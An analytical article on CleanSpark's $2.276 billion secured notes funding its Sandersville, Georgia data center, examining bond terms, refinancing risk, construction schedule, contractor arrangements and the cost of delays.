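CleanSpark sold its notes on September 18, 2026, through what it called a wholly owned subsidiary. NewsBTC's *CleanSpark Prices $2.276B Secured Notes For Sandersville Data Center* (2026) gives the interest rate and maturity, citing the company's SEC filing. The Cailian item on Eastmoney (东方财富网) gives the price and yield.

| Term | Sandersville notes |
|---|---|
| Amount to repay | $2.276 billion |
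| Coupon (interest on the amount owed) | 7.875%, or about $179 million a year |
| Price | 98.5 cents on the dollar |
| Yield to investors | 8.25% |
| Maturity | 2031 |
| Ranking | senior, with pledged assets as security |

The notes sold below 100 cents on the dollar, which is a discount, not a premium as the Eastmoney headline says. CleanSpark received about $2.242 billion before fees and owes $34 million more than that. The discount explains most of a late increase in the size of the sale. CleanSpark sold $49 million more in notes than the $2.227 billion it had proposed, but the cash it raised was only about $15 million above the original amount.

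The bond sale has almost certainly closed. By late November, Baird had reported that the project was fully funded, and CFi.CN that it was fully financed and under construction. CleanSpark's September 30 accounts listed $1.3 billion of liquidity (cash and bitcoin), which included none of the $2.2 billion. Either the money arrived after that date or it sits in an account that only the project can use. Both are plausible, because bond sales often close a week or two after pricing, and lenders to a construction project normally control how the borrower spends the money.

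NewsBTC says the proceeds will pay for infrastructure that can serve both bitcoin mining and more demanding computing. If that is exact, some of the money could go to something other than the leased data center. It is more likely a loose paraphrase, which can be checked against the use-of-proceeds paragraph in the SEC filing.

The *indenture*, the contract between the issuer and its bondholders, is a better source than the press coverage because it should show whether the subsidiary that owes the money also owns the land and holds the lease. That subsidiary may be the unnamed CleanSpark affiliate that Davis Polk represented in the lease negotiations. Bondholders in a deal like this usually take a mortgage on the property, a claim on the rent and a pledge of the subsidiary's shares.

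The indenture should also show what CleanSpark, the parent company, has promised. CleanSpark described its plan as *project financing*, in which lenders rely mainly on one project's income. Under pure project financing, CleanSpark would lose the campus if Sandersville failed but keep its bitcoin and other sites. Lenders to unfinished projects often ask for more, typically a *completion guarantee*, which requires the parent to pay whatever it takes to finish the building. CleanSpark's shareholders would then bear the whole construction risk. If there is no guarantee, CleanSpark could in principle abandon the project, though it would be very reluctant to because it wants to lease 885 MW in Texas.

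### Why CleanSpark borrowed more than its estimate

The notes exceed the top of the July cost range by $176 million and the bottom by $526 million. Interest during construction probably accounts for much of the gap. Interest on the notes is $14.9 million a month, or $209 million over the 14 months from the end of September 2026 to the end of November 2027.

The table adds that to the construction cost, along with the discount, assumed fees of 1.5% and an assumed reserve of six months' interest. Both assumptions are ordinary for this kind of bond, but the actual figures may differ.

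| | Low construction cost | Middle | High construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $1,750 million | $1,925 million | $2,100 million |
| Interest for 14 months | $209 million | $209 million | $209 million |
| Discount on the notes | $34 million | $34 million | $34 million |
| Fees | $34 million | $34 million | $34 million |
| Interest reserve | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
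| Total | $2,117 million | $2,292 million | $2,467 million |
| Notes as a share of the total | 108% | 99% | 92% |

Vecchiarelli told analysts that he was aiming for a *loan-to-cost*, the share of a project's cost that is borrowed, above 90%. Only the right-hand column fits that target. Lenders rarely advance more than a project costs, so the size of the notes suggests that the budget is near $12 million per megawatt, not $10 million. The budget may reach that level because it includes a contingency for overruns, or the extra fit-out work that CleanSpark agreed to do for the tenant. Interest earned on unspent money would offset tens of millions of dollars of the cost.

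Part of the money may also repay CleanSpark for earlier spending. In August the company said it had funded its own share of the project and prepaid for equipment, but its cash barely changed, from $202.6 million at the end of June to $204.8 million at the end of September. It could have paid earlier, sold bitcoin or borrowed against its holdings. The cash flow statement in the annual report should show which. If the notes repaid much of CleanSpark's spending, the company has less of its own money at risk than "fully funded the equity" suggests.

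### Popular but expensive

Investors placed about $10 billion of orders, 4.4 times the amount on sale. But The Information reported that CleanSpark "had to offer investors big concessions" and that bond markets were getting tougher for lower-rated borrowers.

Orders for a bond measure demand at the terms on offer, so generous terms attract more of them. Fund managers who expect to receive only part of what they request also tend to request more. On the August call, Vecchiarelli pointed to a $25 billion bond sale by Alphabet that had drawn about $115 billion of orders. That is 4.6 times the amount sold, nearly the same multiple as CleanSpark's, though Alphabet is one of the strongest borrowers in the world. The multiple is therefore a very weak indicator of credit quality, and the yield is a better one.

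For comparison, Applied Digital, another data center developer with roots in crypto, borrowed through a subsidiary in 2025 to help pay for two buildings in North Dakota. Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Pricing $2.35 Billion of Senior Secured Notes* gives the terms. Cooley's *Core Scientific Prices $3.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026) covers a sale in April 2026, and Stanciuc's *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (2026) covers one that June for Stingray, a West Texas site that Amazon has leased for 15 years. The yields for Applied Digital and Core Scientific are calculated from the coupon and price, assuming five years to maturity.

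| Borrower | Date | Amount | Coupon | Price | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | 2025 | $2.35 billion | 9.25% | 97 | about 10.0% |
| Core Scientific | April 2026 | $3.3 billion | 7.75% | 99.25 | about 7.9% |
| Cipher Digital | June 2026 | $810 million | not given | not given | 6.25% |
| CleanSpark | September 2026 | $2.276 billion | 7.875% | 98.5 | 8.25% |

CleanSpark borrowed on much better terms than Applied Digital had a year earlier. At Applied Digital's coupon, CleanSpark would pay about $31 million more in interest each year. Applied Digital also sold its bonds at twice the discount.

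CleanSpark's yield was, however, two percentage points higher than Cipher's, a difference of about $46 million a year on $2.276 billion. Both companies' deals depend on a lease to one of the largest technology companies (reportedly Meta in CleanSpark's case), and both were sold as high-yield debt. Fleet's notes for its Nevada data center also pay less, at 6.5%.

Timing explains some of the difference if the market had turned against weaker borrowers by September. CleanSpark also needed almost three times as much money as Cipher, and it has yet to finish an AI data center for anyone, while Stingray was not Cipher's first project for Amazon. It's hard to say how much each of these factors cost CleanSpark. In hindsight, the August talk of "attractively priced" financing looks optimistic.

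### Why a strong tenant did not make the notes investment grade

The tenant's credit does not cover the construction risk, and the notes also fall due too early for the rent to repay them. If the whole lease started at the end of 2027, the tenant would pay about $970 million by September 2031, less than half of what CleanSpark will owe. Investors in these notes are therefore relying on CleanSpark to borrow the rest from other lenders in 2031. Hut 8's investment-grade bonds don't carry this refinancing risk.

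The owner's stake is also small, at about $190 million of the $2.47 billion high-cost budget above. An overrun of about 8% would equal the owner's entire contribution. With so little equity to absorb losses first, investors in the notes will want a higher yield whoever the tenant is. A rating agency's report on the notes would set out its assumptions about construction delays and overruns, which are more useful to a reader than the letter grade.

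### What the owner earns

A common test of a property project is its *return on cost*, which is a year's NOI divided by the project's cost. CleanSpark's average NOI of $330 million gives a return of 16% to 19% on the July cost estimate. But that average includes rent from the 2040s. The inferred first-year rent of $248 million gives 12% to 14%.

| Cost used | First-year rent | Average NOI |
|---|---|---|
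| $1.75 billion | 14.2% | 18.9% |
| $2.1 billion | 11.8% | 15.7% |
| $2.47 billion, including financing | 10.1% | 13.4% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the notes' 8.25% yield, since the owner has to pay for the financing too. By that measure, the project's first-year return is only about two percentage points above the cost of its debt. The gap widens every year because the rent rises while the coupon stays fixed.

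After interest, the first full year of rent would leave $69 million and the fourth about $91 million. Tax, head-office costs and any required principal repayments come out of those amounts. Shareholders should not expect cash close to the headline $330 million a year before the 2030s.

Even so, $69 million is a 36% return on a stake of $190 million. This is why Vecchiarelli wants to borrow so much: "you're bringing less equity to the project". But a small stake also makes the return more sensitive to cost overruns. If construction ran 10% over the high estimate and CleanSpark paid the extra $210 million itself, its stake would more than double while the rent stayed the same, and the first-year return would drop to 17%.

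Most of the owner's gain is in the value of the lease. At a 7% discount rate, the initial term is worth about $3.3 billion on the day it starts, or $1.0 billion more than the notes. At 9%, it is worth only $0.5 billion more. CleanSpark's market value initially rose by a similar amount. The company had about 257 million shares outstanding at the end of June, so the jump from $12.36 to $14.45 on the morning of the announcement added roughly $540 million, though some of that presumably reflected hopes about Texas.

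At first-year rents, CleanSpark can cover the interest on the notes only once about 126 MW of the campus's 175 MW is in service. With a single 35 MW hall open, it would fall short by almost $11 million a month. A reserve of the size assumed above would cover that shortfall for about eight months.

### The 2031 deadline

If the whole lease starts at the end of 2027, as assumed earlier, interest would take about $670 million of the $970 million in rent by September 2031, leaving at most $300 million. If CleanSpark put all of that toward the debt, it would still need to refinance about $2.0 billion. If the notes require no repayments before maturity and CleanSpark spends the surplus elsewhere, it would need to refinance the full $2.276 billion.

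A new lender should be willing to refinance the debt if the campus is finished and the tenant is paying. At the end of 2031, the remaining 16 years of rent would be worth about $3.2 billion at a 7% discount rate, or $2.7 billion at 9%. Repaying the full $2.276 billion in equal installments over those 16 years would cost $225 million a year at 6% interest or $257 million at 8%, both less than the $278 million of rent in the fifth year of the lease. At 10% it would cost $291 million, and CleanSpark would have to put in cash, repay more slowly at first or leave some debt outstanding when the lease ends.

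The refinancing looks manageable unless interest rates rise a lot or construction is very late. It could also happen sooner, because the main reason for the high yield is gone once the campus is open. Replacing the notes at 6% would then save about $43 million a year. Issuers of bonds like these usually pay a penalty for repaying in the first few years, so when that penalty shrinks is another term to look up in the indenture.

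The parent company also owes $650 million on convertible notes due in 2030, on which the law firm Katten advised it, and another $1.15 billion on convertible notes due in 2032 (CleanSpark, 2025). Including the project notes due in 2031, the group has almost $4.1 billion to repay or refinance from 2030 to 2032. Holders of the convertible notes may take shares instead of cash, but they will do so only if the share price is high enough, which is least likely if Sandersville has gone badly.

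### How much help the parent could give

CleanSpark's $987 million loss in fiscal 2026 was mostly non-cash, and the company made a $9.8 million profit in the quarter to September. The small amount of cash that mining brings in matters more for Sandersville. Vecchiarelli put earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at $20 million for the June quarter, excluding the bitcoin revaluation. Interest on the notes is $45 million a quarter, so mining could help cover a short gap but could not service the debt.

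The convertible notes pay no interest, and the whole company's interest expense in the June quarter was only $2 million. But shareholders' equity, which absorbs losses before lenders do, fell from $2.18 billion to $761 million in the nine months to June, partly because of losses and partly because CleanSpark spent about $463 million buying back shares.

The remaining source of money is CleanSpark's 13,530 bitcoin, which were worth about $1.13 billion at the end of September, when the price was near $83,600. At the price of about $57,400 that CoinLab listed in late November, they would be worth $776 million. With $205 million in cash, CleanSpark would have somewhat under $1 billion to draw on. This is still several times the $210 million cost of a 10% overrun, but covering that cost would now take about 3,700 coins, compared with 2,500 at the September price.

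CleanSpark may not be able to use all of those coins either. The count includes coins pledged as collateral, which the company appears to have left out of the $917 million of liquidity it reported for June. It has also said it may use bitcoin to buy more sites, which would leave less for construction.

Borrowing against the coins would let CleanSpark avoid selling them at a bad time. It had $400 million of unused bitcoin-backed credit at the end of June. TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Taps Two Prime for $100M Bitcoin-Backed Loan at ~7.7% Interest* (2025) describes one of those credit lines, which requires $160 of bitcoin for every $100 borrowed. If the other lines have the same terms, drawing all $400 million at the November price would require more than 11,000 coins as collateral, over 80% of the total. If bitcoin then fell further, lenders could demand more collateral when CleanSpark had little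 left to pledge. The Two Prime line also ran for only one year from September 2025, so it is worth checking whether CleanSpark renewed it.

The parent company can absorb an ordinary cost overrun but probably couldn't rescue the project from a serious failure, such as a year's delay combined with a bitcoin slump.

### How a shortage of money would show

"Fully funded" means that the money raised covers the budget, but the budget could still be wrong. The best check is to compare the cash still set aside for the project with the remaining construction cost. For example, if a quarterly report showed $900 million of restricted cash and $1.1 billion of remaining cost, the parent company would have to find $200 million. CleanSpark may not publish the remaining cost, but analysts can ask for it, and a revised cost per megawatt would be a strong clue.

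Bitcoin sales are also worth watching. In the September quarter CleanSpark mined 1,708 coins and sold 2,102. The extra 394 coins brought in about $28 million, which is consistent with the modest selling Vecchiarelli described. Several thousand coins in one quarter or a sudden draw on the credit lines would need an explanation. An acquisition could explain either, so it matters where the money went.

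A sale of shares to pay for Sandersville would be a clearer sign of trouble, because CleanSpark explicitly ruled it out in August. More notes from the project subsidiary, or a request that bondholders relax the terms, would also suggest trouble. In Georgia, an unpaid builder can file a lien against the property with the clerk of the county's superior court, so unpaid bills may show up there before any of these problems appear in the accounts.

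## Checking the construction schedule: from site work to the last data hall

CFi.CN reported on November 25, 2026, that construction had started and that CleanSpark still expected to deliver the first data hall in the fourth quarter of 2027. When CleanSpark published its annual results in late November, it had at most 13 months left to get that hall ready on schedule. It will collect no rent until it hands over a hall, and it owes about $15 million a month in interest on the notes.

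### The timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | CleanSpark announces that it has bought the 122-acre parcel |
| May 2026 | Crews are clearing trees and moving earth |
| July 14, 2026 | CleanSpark announces the lease |
| August 6, 2026 | CleanSpark says it has ordered and prepaid the long-lead items |
| September 18, 2026 | CleanSpark prices the notes |
| Late November 2026 | Construction is under way |
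| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Target for the first data hall |
| First quarter of 2028 | Remaining halls (an assumption) |

The last row is an assumption because CleanSpark's managers gave a date for only the first hall when they described the schedule in August. Davis Polk writes of "deliveries to begin" in the fourth quarter, which suggests that the halls will open in stages.

For the debt, a long gap after the first hall opens is a bigger concern than a late opening of the last one. Suppose the campus has five equal halls, each bringing in about $4.1 million a month at the estimated first-year rent. If one opened on December 1, 2027, and the other four at the end of March, rent would fall $43 million short of the interest over those four months. If instead a hall opened every two months until August 2028, the total shortfall would be about $40 million, because rent from the second and third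 halls would start sooner. Rent for calendar 2028 would be $182 million instead of $198 million, still just above the year's interest of $179 million.

The schedule is fast, with the first hall due roughly 14 to 18 months after the lease, while large data centers often take 18 to 24. CleanSpark did not want to spend heavily before it had a tenant, and in May, according to Barchart, it was paying for little more than tree clearing and earthmoving. That early groundwork and the existing substation help, and the first hall is only part of the campus. The target is achievable, but it probably leaves little room for delay.

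### The stages, and how to tell when each is complete

Working backward from a December 2027 handover gives a rough estimate of the date for each stage of the first hall's construction. These dates are not CleanSpark's milestones.

*Groundwork* includes leveling the site, draining it, burying pipes and cable ducts, and pouring foundations. These tasks are harder than clearing trees. Washington County is a center of mining for kaolin, a type of clay, and clay soil can be slow to work in a wet winter. The builder should have poured the first hall's foundations by about January 2027. Aerial photographs would show the foundations, and signed inspection records would confirm that they passed.

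The *building shell* is the frame, walls and roof. It must be weather-tight before the next stage starts, because electricians cannot safely install most indoor equipment in the rain. April 2027 would be a comfortable date for reaching that point. Company presentations often show photos of a steel frame, but the next stage cannot start without a roof.

The *electrical and cooling plant* takes up most of the budget and probably most of 2027. Crews have to install transformers, switchgear, backup batteries, generators, pumps and chillers, then connect them. Installed equipment is weak evidence of completion, because the connections take much of the time. Permanent power reaching the hall is better evidence, and that should happen by about September for a December handover.

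Power can reach the hall only after CleanSpark builds the link from the substation. In August, Schultz said the community had offered to help with the *easements*, the rights to run a line across other people's land (CleanSpark). He did not say CleanSpark had obtained them all. Owners normally record easements with the clerk of the county's superior court, so a reader can look them up.

*Testing* starts in the factory and ends with all the hall's equipment running together. Engineers first start each machine alone, then each complete system, such as the one that supplies chilled water. For the final test, they bring in *load banks*, large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as the computers will. They run the hall at full load and cut the utility supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over. They may also switch off a chiller to check that the spare starts.

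This stage can easily take two or three months, and a project that looks finished can still miss its date here. If a control system fails to start the generators, the engineers have to fix it and repeat the test. A report on the full test, signed by the tenant's engineer and the contractor's, proves completion. CleanSpark is unlikely to publish the report, but an analyst could ask whether the tenant has accepted the results.

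*Handover* normally requires a certificate of occupancy from the local building authority and the tenant's written acceptance. The lease will define what counts as ready for service. Shareholders should then see the first rental income in the accounts. Accounting rules may spread rent evenly over the lease, however, so a cash payment is clearer proof that the tenant has started paying.

The tenant may still need weeks or months to install its computers after handover. CleanSpark's extra fit-out work could complicate the timing if the lease requires any of it to be finished before rent starts.

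### What "ordered and prepaid" covers

In August, CleanSpark told analysts that it had "ordered and prepaid for all data center long lead items for RFS". TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Secures $6.6 Billion Lease and Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financials* describes this as payment for all long-lead equipment. But CleanSpark was discussing the first hall, so "for RFS" may mean only that hall's equipment.

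"Prepaid" may mean that CleanSpark has paid only deposits on the long-lead equipment, or has paid in full for the first hall's equipment alone. If long-lead equipment made up a quarter of the construction estimate, the campus would need $440 million to $525 million of it. CleanSpark had only about $200 million in cash at the end of June, so it probably could not have paid for all of it without drawing on its bitcoin.

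Even after a transformer order is paid, the schedule is secure only if the order has a confirmed place in the factory's production plan and a delivery date that falls before the crews need the transformer. CleanSpark could resolve most of the uncertainty about deliveries by publishing the share of equipment that has passed its factory tests and the share that has reached Georgia.

Prepayment also adds risk, because CleanSpark might have to wait behind other creditors for its money if a supplier went bankrupt before delivery. Buyers can protect themselves with a bank guarantee for the advance, or with a contract that gives them ownership of the equipment as the factory builds it.

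### The contractor

CleanSpark has not named its main contractor. In August, Schultz described the contractor as a general contractor and the tenant's preferred firm for engineering, procurement and construction management (EPCM). It makes many of the mechanical, electrical, plumbing and cooling parts itself, in the United States, and has completed work for the tenant before. The tenant introduced it to CleanSpark.

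The Sandersville contractor could be Submer, a design and construction firm, but nothing in CleanSpark's description of the contractor points to Submer in particular. Parameter's *bitcoin miner cleanspark beats microsoft in ai data center deal* reported that, before the lease, Submer had partnered with CleanSpark to help it develop AI campuses across North America.

Other landlords are more open. King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that worked on Hut 8's construction agreement for Beacon Point, named Jacobs as the builder, working alongside Vertiv, which supports the digital infrastructure systems. An investor can then look up each company's record.

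The contractor's name can probably be found for Sandersville too. Georgia law provides for a *notice of commencement*, which the owner or contractor files with the clerk of the superior court within 15 days of the start of physical work. It lists the contractor, the property's owner and any insurer that has guaranteed the contractor's performance, so it might also show which CleanSpark company owns the land.

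#### Factory-built parts

Schultz said the arrangement would move work "out of the field and into the factory", which should reduce labor on the site and speed up the build. This makes sense in a small town, where a large project will have to bring in many of its electricians. A factory can also assemble pumps and switchgear in any weather, while crews at the site are still pouring concrete.

The tenant already knows the contractor, which should also save time. The contractor knows how the tenant wants its cooling laid out and what the tenant's engineers look for in a test, so it should make fewer design changes after work begins. This experience is more valuable to CleanSpark than it would be to an established developer because CleanSpark has never finished an AI data center.

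Relying on one firm for both the parts and the building has drawbacks, however. If its factory falls behind, both will be late, and CleanSpark may struggle to find parts elsewhere that fit the design. A flaw in a standard cooling unit could appear in every hall. The contractor may hope for more work from the tenant than from CleanSpark, which would give it a reason to side with the tenant in a dispute over what "ready" means. CleanSpark should have its own engineers inspect the work and witness the tests.

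The choice probably makes an on-time first hall more likely, but it also raises the chance that a single problem delays the whole campus.

#### Who pays if the contractor is late

Schultz called the firm both an EPCM contractor and a "design builder", and the two arrangements can divide risk differently. Under a typical EPCM contract, the firm designs the project, buys on the owner's behalf and manages the trade contractors for a fee. The owner pays the costs, including most overruns. A design-builder more often promises a finished building for a fixed or maximum price and pays for overruns itself.

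Either contract can require *liquidated damages*, a set payment for each day of delay, but the total is usually capped. If an EPCM firm earned a 4% fee on $1.75 billion of work and its damages were capped at that fee, CleanSpark could recover at most $70 million, slightly more than a quarter of a year's rent. Under a $1.75 billion design-build contract with a 10% cap, it could recover up to $175 million. These percentages are examples, and the actual contract is among the most useful documents a lender could share with an investor.

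### The cutover from mining

Sandersville has about 22% of CleanSpark's mining capacity. Miners measure capacity in *exahash*, a billion billion guesses per second at the number that wins the next batch of bitcoin. Schultz appears to have put Sandersville at 11 exahash in August, although the unit is garbled in the transcript. Spears (2025), in *Inside CleanSpark's FY 2025 earnings call*, gave 50 exahash for the whole company.

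Sandersville's share of the company is similar when measured by power. AllMind's *CLSK Q4 2025 Earnings Call* records more than a gigawatt live across the company, so Sandersville's 248 MW was a little under a quarter. That share may have changed since then. CleanSpark operated 245,199 mining machines at the end of 2025, according to Quartr's *CleanSpark (CLSK) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), but CFi.CN counted about 200,000 in November 2026.

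If Sandersville accounted for 22% of the September quarter's $120.9 million revenue, its share would be about $27 million. The finished campus should bring in about $62 million of rent a quarter in its first year, nearly all of it net operating income.

Schultz said mining would keep the site productive "until the day of cutover". If the halls open in stages, there will probably be several cutovers. The city's contract limits the site to 248 MW, and a 35 MW hall needs up to 50 MW once cooling, losses and reserve are included. If the mine is using the full supply, CleanSpark will have to turn off about a fifth of the machines to test the first hall at full load, before that hall brings in any rent. The lost income will be small, since a fifth of the mine earned well under $1 million a month after direct costs in mid-2026.

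Schultz said CleanSpark could install its modular mining equipment at a new site within 90 days of the site getting power. CleanSpark has a reason not to wait too long to move the Sandersville machines, because the number of new bitcoins awarded to miners will halve around April 2028, as it does about every four years.

When an analyst asked about mining after this *halving*, Schultz said the business was hard to forecast and that he did not know what the next 24 months would bring. In the June 2026 quarter, CleanSpark earned about $72,000 per coin and had direct costs of roughly $45,000. After the halving, the same electricity would produce half as many coins, raising the direct cost to nearly $90,000 per coin. A higher bitcoin price would help, as would competitors shutting down, since the remaining miners would win more coins. Without either, a mine still running at Sandersville in the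 summer of 2028 could be losing money.

### What a late quarter would cost

If every data hall opened three months late, CleanSpark would miss about $62 million of first-year rent over those months and still owe $45 million of interest.

| Item | On time | One quarter late |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $62 million | nothing |
| Mining income after direct costs | nothing | $5 million to $10 million |
| Interest on the notes | –$45 million | –$45 million |
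| Cash left or needed | $17 million | –$35 million to –$40 million |

The high end of the mining estimate uses the June quarter's margin, and the low end uses the late-November bitcoin price of about $57,400. Both figures are from before the halving, so mining would probably earn less if the delay ran into the summer of 2028.

CleanSpark would owe the interest even without a delay, but a delay means no rent arrives to pay it. Two late quarters would use up the entire $90 million interest reserve assumed in the financing estimate.

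If the 20-year term starts only at handover, CleanSpark postpones the $62 million in rent instead of losing it. But receiving every payment three months later lowers the value of the lease by about $55 million at a 7% discount rate, only slightly less than the loss of the rent itself. Any rent reduction or termination under the lease would add to the loss.

Keeping crews and equipment on the site for another three months would also cost money, and CleanSpark might have to pay overtime to limit the delay. These costs could exceed the missing rent if the delay came from a serious defect rather than a late delivery.

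### A delay at Denton, Texas

Core Scientific, another bitcoin miner, fell behind schedule in 2025 while converting its site at Denton, Texas, for the neocloud CoreWeave. The site was to supply about 260 MW. That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that rain and wind had stopped crews from pouring concrete and set the project back about 60 days, and that design changes had caused further delay.

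The delay first affected the tenant, CoreWeave. On November 10, 2025, it cut its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–$5.35 billion to $5.05–$5.15 billion because a data center developer was running late. Its shares fell about 16% the next day. CoreWeave said the affected customer had agreed to push back the delivery dates and the end of the contract, which preserved the contract's full value.

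Denton is a fairly close comparison, since a miner was building for an AI tenant at a site that already had power. It shows that an ordinary problem can cause serious trouble. A 60-day delay across Sandersville would hold back about $41 million of rent. The delay would barely affect the revenue of a tenant like Meta, which might therefore be more patient than CoreWeave could be, but a company with that much bargaining power also has less reason to give up a rent reduction.

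Crews have to pour foundations outdoors, so factory-built parts would not have prevented the problem at Denton. For the same reason, the winter of 2026–27 is important for Sandersville. The design changes are another reason to value a contractor that already knows the tenant.

### Warning signs

- CleanSpark replaces "ready for service" with a looser phrase, such as "energized" or "substantially complete", while keeping the same date.
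- The first hall has no roof by early summer 2027.
- The power link has no recorded easements by spring 2027, or no visible construction by summer.
- The mine is still running at full power in November 2027. Unless the city has supplied extra electricity, the first hall probably isn't being tested at full load.
- CleanSpark reports progress on the first hall but will not date the others, even after the first has opened.
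- CleanSpark changes its main contractor, or the tenant changes the design after the plant has arrived.
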